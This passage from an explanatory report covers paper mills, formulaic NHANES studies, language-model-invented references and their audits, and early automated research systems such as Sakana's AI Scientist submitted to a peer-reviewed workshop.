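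Correction rates are an imperfect measure of how closely people check a topic for fraud. Authors request many corrections themselves, to fix a misspelled name or a mislabelled figure, whereas mill retractions often begin with sleuths, some of whom have specialized in exactly these RNAs. But attention from people looking for fraud would have to be extremely uneven to explain a fortyfold difference, so mills probably prefer topics that suit a template.

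### Doubling every year and a half

To estimate growth, the team merged dozens of lists that sleuths and researchers had compiled, including the Screener's tortured phrases. This gave 32,786 suspected mill papers. They counted these by publication year and fitted an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time. They did the same for three other groups of papers.

| Papers per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth in one year (%) | Growth in ten years at that rate |
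|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 | 59 | about 100 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 | 23 | about 8 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 | 21 | about 7 times |
| All papers | 15.0 | 5 | 1.6 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the first. The trend in the top row is unlikely to continue for long, because if it did, mill papers would soon outnumber all others.

Journals had retracted 28.7 percent of the suspected papers that the team could find in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The team expects only about a quarter will ever be retracted and about a tenth will ever be in a journal that a database has dropped. Web of Science and Scopus each drop around a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers. Publishers now retract papers faster and issue most retractions in batches of more than ten.

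The team acknowledges that all of these figures depend on which papers people have reported, and adds that many experts think most mill papers remain undetected. Part of the trend could also come from more people checking recent papers, since the Screener began in 2021 and there were far more sleuths in 2020 than in 2012.

The team's estimate can be checked against CNRS News's yearly counts of papers with tortured phrases, which come from a test that treats every year alike. Between 2018 and 2021 these counts doubled about every 1.6 years, very close to the estimate. They cover only three years and one kind of cheating, so they support the estimate for that period but are weak evidence about mills in general.

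On his blog, Richardson explains the growth with a game that economists use to study cooperation. Five players each get 10 dollars and can put it into a shared pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally. If everyone pays in, the pot grows from 50 to 75 dollars and each player gains 5. If one player keeps the money, the pot grows from 40 to 60 and everyone gets 12, so the four who paid gain 2 dollars and the one who didn't gains 12. In experiments, players pay in less and less unless someone punishes the cheats. Richardson complains that retraction and deindexing are too rare to be much of a punishment, and a three in four chance of keeping the paper probably does little to deter a buyer.

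### Screening at submission

Publishers now use several tools to stop mill papers before publication, which is cheaper than retracting them. Papermill Alarm, made by the British company Clear Skies, compares a manuscript's title and abstract with those of known mill papers and rates their similarity. The STM Integrity Hub, which belongs to the publishers' association STM, lets publishers run such checks in one place and see whether an author has sent the same manuscript to several of them. No publisher could detect these duplicate submissions alone, because journals keep submissions confidential.

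Wiley announced its own tool in March 2024, a few months after the worst of the Hindawi retractions. It also looks for similarities to known mill papers, and it checks for tortured phrases, machine-written text, unusual publication records, false identities and papers that don't suit the journal. The last check would have caught the study of the table tennis market in Hindawi's issue on wireless energy.

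Wiley's tool flagged up to one in seven submissions to hundreds of its journals. Editors seldom investigate a manuscript that they can simply reject, so the figure doesn't show how many of the flagged submissions came from paper mills and how many came from honest authors.

Unlike a retraction, a rejection leaves no public record, so a mill can send the rejected paper to another journal the same day. If that journal uses the same screening software, an unchanged text will get the same score, and the mill has to rewrite it or find a journal that doesn't screen. Some mills instead send a paper to several journals at once and keep the first acceptance. The Hub can detect these duplicate submissions, but only between publishers that take part.

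Text screening also has blind spots, so some researchers look at authors instead. Porter and McIntosh, in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024), mapped who had written papers with whom, since people who buy authorship slots end up with co-authors they have never met. A text detector can catch a mill's first paper, but a map of authors needs several papers before a pattern appears. In their data, the map showed the rise of the mills in 2017, about a year later than tortured phrases did. Once a suspicious network has been identified, any new paper by someone in it stands out immediately, however well written it is. Papers with few authors were harder to match.

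### A classifier for cancer papers

The makers of one screening tool published its errors, so outsiders can judge them in detail. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues started with 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database attributes to mills, and an equal number that they presumed were genuine. They used most of these to train BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to classify text. The tool scores how closely each sentence of a title and abstract resembles mill papers, and flags the paper if the average score is high enough.

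They then tested it on papers outside its training data. It caught 239 of 276 mill papers (87 percent) and wrongly flagged 12 of 275 presumed genuine ones (about 4 percent). In a second test, on papers that image sleuths had listed, it again caught 87 percent and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent.

When most papers are genuine, even a small error rate can make a large share of flags wrong. If 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers came from mills, the program would flag 87 of them and 36 (4 percent) of the 900 genuine papers. About three in ten flags would then be wrong, the same figure Scancar and colleagues give. If only 30 in 1,000 came from mills, the program would correctly flag 26 papers and wrongly flag 39, so most flags would be wrong.

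The choice of genuine papers is the weakest part of the study. Scancar and colleagues needed papers that were almost certainly not from mills, so they took them from four leading journals, from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and from highly cited Taiwanese work. Only 101 of the genuine papers used for training came from mainland China, all from the four leading journals. A competent but routine study from a Chinese provincial hospital is unlike any of these, and the tests don't show how often the program would flag one.

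Scancar and colleagues' test results leave open whether the program is biased against Chinese writing, a serious question for a tool that flagged 36 percent of Chinese cancer papers and 2 percent of American ones. They argue that a biased program would not have missed so many Chinese mill papers, because 90 percent of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, against 47 percent of all the test papers. But half of the test papers were controls, and few of those were Chinese, so about nine in ten of the mill papers must have had first authors in China. The program therefore missed Chinese mill papers in proportion to their share of all the mill papers in the test.

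Three journals at a large publisher are testing the program on new submissions. People make the final decisions, and the journals never reject a paper because of the score alone. They don't tell authors that the program has flagged them, so that mills can't learn which templates to drop. This also means that honest authors who are flagged have no chance to explain.

### How many papers come from mills

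Scancar and colleagues ran the program on 2.65 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.87 percent. After correcting for wrongly flagged papers and missed mill papers, the estimated share from mills is about 7 percent using the error rates from the first test and about 10 percent using those from the second. The true figure is lower if the program wrongly flags ordinary Chinese papers more often than it does the controls, and higher if mills use templates not yet found in retracted papers.

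The other estimates in circulation measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Share from mills | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in biology and medicine | 3% | Clear Skies compared texts with known mill papers |
| Cancer papers, 1999-2024 | 9.87% flagged | Scancar and colleagues' classifier, before allowing for errors |
| Submissions to Wiley journals using its tool | up to 14% flagged | Several automated checks on each manuscript |
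| Submissions to individual journals | 2% to 46% | Publishers' own reports, which Scancar and colleagues quote |

The figures for submissions are higher partly because a mill paper can be submitted many times. Suppose three of every 100 papers come from mills. If each genuine paper goes to one and a half journals on average and each mill paper goes to eight, journals will receive about 170 submissions, 24 of them from mills. That is about one in seven submissions, although only 3 percent of the papers are fake. Real mills may behave differently, but the example shows that 3 percent and one in seven can both be right.

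The classifier also provides a second check on the growth rate, since it applies one standard to every year. It flagged about 1 percent of cancer papers in the early 2000s, when few if any mills existed, so most of those flags were probably mistakes. By the early 2020s it flagged more than 15 percent. The flagged share therefore doubled just under four times in about twenty years, far slower than once every year and a half, though the total number of cancer papers also grew and the share did not rise steadily. The rise is real on this evidence, but the doubling time of 1.5 years probably partly reflects better searching, or describes only the few years when mills grew fastest.

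The share of papers flagged peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to keep mill papers out, that mills may have changed their templates after language models became available, or that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. Their program can't distinguish a mill that has stopped from one that writes differently. In 2022, it flagged more than 10 percent of cancer papers even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

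### Planted listings and altered titles

Mills also try to mislead the people who study them. Abalkina matched International Publisher's offers to published articles using the titles on the firm's website. By October 2021, the Russian business in the BuyTheBy collection, almost certainly the same firm, had noticed that researchers were monitoring it and had added 17,763 fake contracts to its site. Richardson and colleagues found that the business had based the fake contracts' titles on articles that were already published.

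The fakes outnumbered the 7,907 real contracts by more than two to one. Anyone who matched titles without checking for fakes would have accused thousands of authors who had bought nothing, and one such accusation could have discredited the whole method. The researchers could remove the fakes because the firm had made them carelessly, all with a price of zero and no working payment button. Fakes with real prices and working buttons would be much harder to detect.

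Other evasions are simpler. Mills change the text of an article after advertising it, which protects the customer from a title search, and the paper often appears in a different journal from the one advertised. The Indian business in the collection turned off the export function on its Telegram channel after the researchers downloaded its messages in July 2024. It may have done so for other reasons, but the change makes its later advertisements harder to copy.

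It is harder to establish whether mills also change how they write in response to detectors. Porter and McIntosh found that papers with tortured phrases declined in 2022, a year after the Screener started. They thought publishers might have begun checking submissions for the phrases, or mills might have stopped producing them. Either would cause the same decline in published papers, so telling them apart would require rejected manuscripts, which publishers do not release.

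### Citations without readers

In October 2026, a group including Adrian Barnett and Baptiste Scancar, two of the researchers behind the cancer classifier, published evidence that mill papers are cited more than genuine ones. Citations increase the harm a mill paper can do. The classifier had flagged 4,085 (12.3 percent) of 33,159 articles published in 20 leading cancer journals between 2012 and 2023. According to Rediff, an Indian news site, the flagged papers received 50 to 100 percent more citations than the others in their first one to three years, although fewer people read them or opened them online. Most of the citations came from other flagged papers.

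Journals as well as buyers benefit from this. In *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, a Chinese news report on the preprint, Xu (2026) wrote that flagged papers supplied 57 percent of the citations to *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. The researchers calculated that this raised the second journal's citation rate by 10 to 21 percent a year. A higher citation rate attracts more submissions and makes an authorship slot in that journal worth more to buyers. BioMed Central, which publishes both journals, said it was reviewing the findings. Barnett thinks mills sell the citations together with the paper, as Hindawi's investigators had also concluded.

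Adam Day, who founded Clear Skies, pointed out that earlier research had found false positives with this kind of program. Day makes a rival tool, but he is right. Barnett accepts that some of the 4,085 papers are genuine but replies that the sample is large enough for the pattern to hold. A large sample may not help if the program tends to flag genuine papers on fashionable topics such as microRNAs, because those papers would naturally cite one another and collect citations quickly.

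The low readership is better evidence, because popular topics should bring more readers too. Scancar told reporters that more citations with fewer readers "makes no sense, as citations come from readers". This is a little too strong, because plenty of honest authors copy references from other bibliographies without opening the papers. But they do that with every kind of paper, so it would not explain why the gap between citations and readers is so much wider for the flagged ones.

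### Guidelines, reviews and AI answers

In March 2022 an academic complained on Twitter that someone had plagiarized their work. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) describes what followed. The corresponding author of the suspect paper had given two almost identical Hotmail addresses, and the paper acknowledged funding from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network in Dhaka, which was missing from the standard registry of research organizations. The network was fictitious, but its name appeared as an affiliation or a funder on 120 publications, mostly from 2019 to 2022, by 312 authors in 40 countries. A graduate student in Hong Kong, who later left his programme, was an author on all of them and had also reviewed hundreds of manuscripts for journals.

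By January 2026, other papers had cited these 120 publications 7,042 times, and half of them had at least 41 citations. Publishers had retracted three. Some of the authors later held public grants, and McIntosh and colleagues count more than $117 million in funding linked to people listed as authors on the network's papers. Some of that money predates the network, and many of the authors may not have known what they had joined, so the figure is a better measure of how much funding was linked to the network than of how much was lost.

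Other researchers posted a second analysis online at the end of August 2026. It covers nearly 2,000 papers with at least one co-author who gave the network as their institution. According to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026), patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. McIntosh and colleagues had searched full texts for the network's name and found only 140 documents, so the two groups must have counted different things. A guideline may cite a paper only as background, without basing any treatment on it. Still, guideline writers are supposed to check their sources more carefully than most, and they did not notice that the institution was fictitious.

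Fabricated papers can do more direct damage in a systematic review, which collects every study on a question and often averages the results. Suppose ten trials of equal size have tested a drug. Eight are genuine and find no benefit, while two are fabricated and report 30 percent fewer deaths. The average is 6 percent fewer deaths, which a doctor might well act on. Reviewers could leave out retracted trials, but journals have retracted fewer than three in ten of the suspected papers in Richardson and colleagues' collection, and the rest look like any other study.

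Language models have the same difficulty, since developers train them on published papers and many AI search tools look up papers to answer questions. Richardson and colleagues warned in 2025 that these models could not yet tell good research from fraudulent research, and that more fraud would make this harder. This was their judgement, and they did not measure how often mill papers end up in answers. A search tool that favours highly cited papers would tend to choose the flagged cancer papers over genuine ones from the same journals.

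## Language models and formulaic papers, 2023-2026

From late 2022, ChatGPT made fluent scientific English almost free, so people copying published papers no longer needed text-spinning software. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found that published studies reworded by language models had similarity scores below the levels at which plagiarism software usually alerts an editor.

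A mill can also avoid copying altogether by downloading real data from a public health survey, running a real analysis and having a language model write up the result. Such a paper has no invented measurements, reused images or wrong gene sequences, so it passes the checks that sleuths developed for earlier fakes. But it may still add nothing to knowledge. These formulaic papers repeat one analysis template with the variables changed.

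### One predictor, one disease

Many formulaic papers use NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Every two years it recruits around 10,000 new participants, who answer questions, have a physical examination and give samples for laboratory tests. The latest round has more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data without registering, and free software extracts and prepares them. The survey is so well respected that using it can give a paper "instant credibility", according to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*.

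In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases for articles with NHANES in the title, together with words such as "association" and "cross-sectional". Two researchers screened the results, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 341 papers, published in 147 journals, that each linked a single predictor, such as a vitamin level, to a single health condition.

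| Year | Single-predictor NHANES papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The number of NHANES papers of all kinds about doubled, from 2,535 in 2022 to 5,182 in 2024 by Maupin and colleagues' count, while the single-predictor papers increased almost sixfold. Going by the main author's affiliation, 2 of the 25 single-predictor papers from 2014 to 2020 came from China, compared with 292 of the 316 since then.

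Language models can't have started this growth. Journals published 33 of these papers in 2022, eight times the earlier average, and their authors must have written nearly all of them before ChatGPT was released. Free data and ready-made software were probably enough to start it. Language models may have sped it up by removing most of the remaining work.

In most of the papers, the authors calculate an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a disease between people with high and low values of a predictor, and adjust it for age, sex, smoking and education. They can then change the predictor or the disease and repeat the analysis. One group sent two papers on body shape to two journals at the same time, one about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and both journals accepted. Authors can also swap the two variables. One paper treats C-reactive protein, a sign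 of inflammation, as a predictor of gum disease, while another treats a raised level of the protein as the outcome. NHANES examines each participant only once, so its data cannot show which variable came first.

Suchak and colleagues also checked whether authors used all the available data. Of 14 papers on one blood measure, the systemic immune-inflammation index, 10 left out some years. Two of the papers linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020. A paper may have a good reason for leaving out years, for example if the survey did not measure another necessary variable in those years. But if the authors don't give a reason, readers can't tell whether they tried several periods and chose the one that gave the result they wanted.

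### What chance alone can produce

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one found if there were no real link. This threshold therefore produces a false positive in about one in twenty tests where no real link exists.

The 341 papers covered 169 predictors and 138 health conditions, which make 23,322 possible pairs. If none of the pairs were related, testing them all at the 5 percent significance level would still produce about 1,166 significant results, more than three times the number of papers. If 1,000 pairs were related and the tests detected 80 percent of them, there would be 800 true findings and about 1,116 false ones from the other 22,322 pairs. About 58 percent of the significant results would then be false, even if nobody had faked data or made a mistake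 in the analysis.

Choosing which survey years to report further increases the risk of a false positive. Someone who tests one pair of unrelated variables separately in ten of the two-year surveys, at the 5 percent significance level, has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A paper that reports only that survey gives readers no sign that the others were tested.

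In a large survey, many variables are weakly correlated because poverty, age and smoking affect them all. A formulaic paper can therefore report a real correlation that is of no use to a doctor.

Researchers who test many pairs of variables at once normally correct for this by demanding stronger evidence for each. Each formulaic paper reports only one pair, so there is nothing to correct within it. Suchak and colleagues applied the correction across the 28 papers on depression, the most popular condition. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each according to its rank. With 28 results, the limit is about 0.00045 times the rank. The thirteenth smallest p-value was 0.002, below its limit of about 0.006. The next two were both 0.008 and the rest were between 0.02 and 0.05, all above their limits, so 13 of the 28 results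 remained significant.

Thirteen of the 28 results survived, including those from all four papers published before 2023. The 15 that failed all came from papers published in 2023 or 2024. Four papers is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if authors had begun to search for publishable pairs instead of starting from a question.

Suchak and colleagues accept that the correction is open to argument. Scientists who test one idea in good faith don't usually adjust for what other teams have tested. But the calculation includes only the 28 published results. If the teams that published them also tested other predictors and left them out, the limits should be even stricter, and no one outside those teams knows how many they tested.

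### The same study six times

If authors choose pairs from the same list, some will choose the same pair. Maupin and colleagues looked for these repeats among NHANES papers published between January 2021 and July 2025. They searched titles for 217 predictors and 162 outcomes, then read the titles and abstracts of matching papers. Papers counted as redundant if they studied the same predictor and outcome with only small differences, such as the survey years or age range. A study of cancer survivors, for example, did not count as a repeat of a study of the general population.

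They found 411 redundant papers, 12 percent of the 3,465 that matched their lists. Three of them appeared in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Three of the pairs had six papers each. One was chronic kidney disease and the oxidative balance score, which rates diet and lifestyle, and all six of its papers came out within a year. On 29 occasions, *Frontiers in Nutrition* published a paper on a pair it had already covered, and an editor could have found the earlier paper by searching the journal's website.

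Repetition can make a weak result look well established. Three of the papers linked low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. According to Maupin and colleagues, the three papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful analysis had two.

The problem extends beyond NHANES. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025) warns about papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study, a collection of worldwide health estimates. It also mentions low-quality papers using two-sample Mendelian randomization, often with data from UK Biobank. This method uses inherited genetic variants as a stand-in for an exposure, such as high cholesterol, and tests whether people with those variants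 get a disease more often. As with NHANES, authors can change the exposure and the disease and keep the rest of the analysis the same. The guidelines give no counts, so it is unclear whether such papers are as common with these datasets as with NHANES.

Suchak and colleagues recommend that data providers require users to register and that papers include an account number. UK Biobank already requires researchers to apply for access, so registration alone evidently doesn't prevent formulaic papers, but it would let a provider see that one account had tested hundreds of pairs. Suchak and colleagues also want journals to reject formulaic papers before review and to appoint statistical reviewers. Some publishers have tightened their rules since, but Maupin and colleagues suspect that the papers may have gone elsewhere, as ARDA's did when Scopus dropped its journals.

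### More papers, and polish as a signal

Reviewers have often treated good writing as a rough sign of good work. Clear, precise English took time and usually practice in the field, so a well-written paper was somewhat more likely to be carefully researched. A 2025 *Science* study of preprints found that authors produced more papers after they began using language models, and that complex, polished writing was no longer a reliable sign of a paper's merit. Reviewers are now less likely to mark down a sound study by someone who struggles with English, but editors have more papers to assess and must judge the research itself.

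In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase among authors whose papers cite works that don't exist. Before 2023, senior authors with such papers on the preprint server arXiv had published 62 percent fewer papers than comparable authors. By 2025 the gap had closed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models may let a fringe of inexperienced or careless researchers produce large numbers of inaccurate papers.

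That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates it. Someone who wrote ten papers in 2025 had ten times as many chances to include an invented reference as someone who wrote one. Authors caught this way would therefore tend to have recently become more productive, even if language models had no effect on how much anyone wrote.

### References to papers that don't exist

A language model asked for a reference can cite a nonexistent paper with a believable title, a suitable journal and real specialists as authors. In a September 2026 preprint from Columbia University, 26 models invented 55 percent of the medical references that the researchers asked for, according to a Columbia press release carried by Business News This Week (*Fake references are not only a medical problem*, 2026).

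The same Columbia team, led by Maxim Topaz, has run two large audits of references in published papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported on the first, which covered biomedical papers and appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The second, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) that October, covered physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. In both, software compared the title in each reference with the record for its identification number, then searched elsewhere for titles that did not match.

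| | Biomedicine (*Lancet*) | Science and engineering (*PNAS*) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,471,758 | 500,000 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 21.6 million |
| Number a reference needed to be checked | PubMed ID | DOI |
| Papers with an invented reference, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |
| Whole period, per 10,000 papers | 11.4 | 12.4 |

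Over the whole period, the two rates are almost the same, but the rate grew about tenfold in biomedicine and less than fourfold in the other fields. The number of references checked doesn't explain this difference, because it was similar in both audits, at about 39 per paper in the first and 43 in the second. The dates don't explain it either. The first audit ended in February 2026 and the second in March, so the second should have caught slightly more of a rising trend.

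Differences between fields probably matter more. In the *PNAS* audit, the rate ranged from 4.3 per 10,000 papers in chemistry to 25.6 in physics, so an average depends heavily on which fields it includes. Authors in some of these fields may also have started using language models earlier, which would give a higher rate in 2023 and slower growth afterwards. False alarms could have raised the 2023 figure too. Two experts checked 400 of the flagged references by hand and confirmed 85.8 percent. If false alarms were equally common every year, removing them would raise the growth from under fourfold to nearly fivefold, still well below the growth in biomedicine.

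The identification numbers are a larger problem for both audits. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz's team excluded the 23 percent of biomedical references that had no PubMed ID. Invented references often lack one because the cited paper doesn't exist.

Zhao and colleagues used a method that includes references without a number. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers and counted those they couldn't find. Some references had always been missing because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over the share missing before 2023. In PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team used, the excess reached 0.27 percent of references by August 2025, or roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers at about 51 references per paper. Topaz's team found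 about one per 200 papers at the end of that year, a rate nearly thirty times lower.

Zhao and colleagues think their estimate of 1 in 277 is probably too low, because they counted only references with nonexistent titles. It could be too high if authors have begun to cite more new or obscure work that databases don't list, but it is best read as a minimum.

Existing checks catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the invented references in manuscripts sent to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed preprints from the biology server bioRxiv into journals and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, contained a total of 100 invented references, although three to five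 reviewers had read each paper.

### Looking up references and testing tables

Faulty references are among the easiest problems for a journal to check because software can look up a reference in seconds. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, authors and identification numbers, and works they could not find.

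| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. At that rate, an author with 40 correct references would have to defend 20 of them. The tools often misread references in PDF files, and their databases are incomplete. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but false alarms were so common throughout that no editor should reject a paper on the tools' results alone.

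*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes similar difficulties in research on computing education. Its authors began with 464 suspicious references and, after checking by hand, were sure that only 30 were invented. Large audits need much greater accuracy. The *PNAS* audit flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references, so a tool that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 sound references would have produced about 2,160 false alarms, nearly twice the number the audit flagged.

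General chatbots may also be able to detect fabricated citations. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, planted ten nonexistent references and ten with wrong details among 100 citations from student dissertations. Claude found all ten nonexistent references and Gemini found nine. This was a small pilot, and the paper doesn't report how many sound references the chatbots wrongly flagged. Such false alarms were the main weakness of the other tools.

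Invented results are harder to check than invented references because there is no database to search. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) looks for them in the tables of papers on language processing. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a table's headings and labels are, and then how predictable its digits are. Fabricated tables have headings as ordinary as those in real ones, but their numbers are more unusual for that kind of table. Genuine tables also contain more numbers that fit together arithmetically, such as a gain that equals the difference between two other results.

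Huang and colleagues tested the program on papers they generated themselves and report an AUROC of 0.987. This means that, given a random fabricated paper and a random genuine one, the program gives the fabricated one the higher score 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure fell to 88.3 percent on papers from a newer language model that was not represented in the program's training data. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables without the surrounding text scored 66 percent.

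The drop suggests that the program would need regular retraining. It has been tried in only one field, on fakes made for the test, and real mills may write differently. The program can't help with formulaic papers from NHANES, because their numbers come from real measurements. For those, an editor would do better to search for earlier papers on the same pair.

### Careless authors and deliberate ones

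Many authors who cite nonexistent papers are probably careless rather than dishonest. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he began his audits after a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary added a false reference. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor noticed it.

*PNAS* retracted a commentary in July 2026 for a similar reason. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed ID numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. The ID numbers presumably belonged to real papers, but most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, against the journal's rules.

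Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91 percent of the affected biomedical papers had only one or two invented references, and that many were probably honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also found that most of the growth came from papers with a few missing references each. But in the *PNAS* audit, 27 papers with at least five invented references accounted for more than a third of the total. In the biomedical audit, one cancer paper had invented 18 of the 30 references that the team could check. Topaz was more worried by a group of 11 papers that one journal published in a single year. They shared the same two authors, covered several unrelated subjects, and together contained 15 invented references. That looks much more like a mill, though Topaz doesn't say it was one.

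None of these studies can reliably tell honest authors from mills. Topaz's team did not investigate why any particular reference was false. Zhao and colleagues found more missing references in fields where authors seemed to use language models more (a correlation of 0.44), but a correlation between fields can't show what an individual author did. Suchak and colleagues say they are not attributing individual papers to mills. Maupin and colleagues suggest that some of the redundant papers were written innocently, by newcomers using a language model to enter a field without knowing what others had already published. This is more believable when two groups submitted at about the same time than when the earlier paper was already out, and both cases occurred.

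In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand his sources and had not checked them. The journal also reported evidence of manipulated peer review, according to Ifeng, but would not give details.

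## Automated research systems judged by acceptance, 2024-2026

A person still has to choose the variables for a formulaic paper and submit the result, whereas automated research systems propose a question, write and run the code, analyse the results and draft the paper. They usually work in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. Many developers judge the papers by acceptance, real or simulated. Some submit a generated paper to a conference and report its acceptance as evidence that the system works. Others use an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers as a peer reviewer would, to choose between drafts. One team also used an automated reviewer's scores as the reward for training the model that writes the papers.

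### Sakana's AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI presented its AI Scientist in 2024 and a second version in 2025. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how both work.

The 2024 version needs a person to supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. It proposes variations on that program, rates each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches the literature for up to ten rounds to discard ideas already published. It then runs up to five experiments on the idea it selects. If the code crashes, the system uses the error message to try to repair it, up to four times. It keeps notes on the results, fills in a conference template section by section, looks for papers to cite and passes the manuscript to an automated reviewer. The developers' prompt tells the model to behave like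 an ambitious doctoral student who hopes to publish an important paper.

The 2025 version writes its own starting program. It gets a simple prototype working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes components one at a time to see which matter. At each stage it tries many variants in parallel. A model that can read images checks each variant's plots, and the system marks variants with errors or misleading plots as faulty. It then repairs some of the faulty variants, while a language model uses the results and plots to pick the most promising of the rest for further development. One paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

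Simulated acceptance does not affect these choices. Sakana's team used the automated reviewer to compare versions of the whole system, and the scores it gave rose with newer underlying models and more computing time per paper. The team took this as a sign that later versions would be much better, but that inference depends on the reviewer's accuracy.

### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025, to have human reviewers judge the system too, the team submitted three papers written by the newer version to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects ideas in deep learning that didn't work. Its organizers and the conference leadership had agreed to the experiment, and a university ethics board had approved it.

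People chose the three papers by filtering the system's output at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the paper described, and that the formatting was correct. Nobody edited the papers. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three generated papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), this put it in the top 45 percent of submissions. The paper tested a way of training a network that processes sequences and reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The other two papers fell short of the threshold. The organizers said they would probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team had decided beforehand to withdraw every generated paper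 after review, because it did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for such work.

The workshop accepted 70 percent of its submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At that rate, three ordinary submissions have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). Even if each paper had only a one in five chance, at least one would be accepted almost half the time. So the result is compatible with a system about as good as the workshop's usual authors and with a much worse one. Sakana's researchers also reviewed the three papers and thought that one met the standard for a workshop and none met the standard for the main conference.

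The filtering makes the result harder to interpret. Yamada and colleagues correctly argue that without it the system would have produced the same three papers, among others and at greater cost. But measuring how often the system writes an acceptable paper requires counting those other papers too.

Later accounts made the result sound more impressive. Sakana AI announced it as “the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a rigorous human peer-review process”. *Nature* published the work in its issue of 26 March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), with the team's names in a different order. The article says that the paper passed the first round of review at a workshop, and its abstract gives the 70 percent acceptance rate.

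Another company, Intology, reported a stronger result for its system Zochi, a paper in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) think that even such an acceptance is weak evidence of a system's reliability. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and report only those accepted. Sakana's team avoided this problem at the submission stage by reporting all three of its submissions and sending them nowhere else.

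Kirgis and colleagues' other objection, which applies to both companies, is that a single acceptance depends a good deal on luck, as it does for papers by people. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again.

### How automated reviewers compare with people

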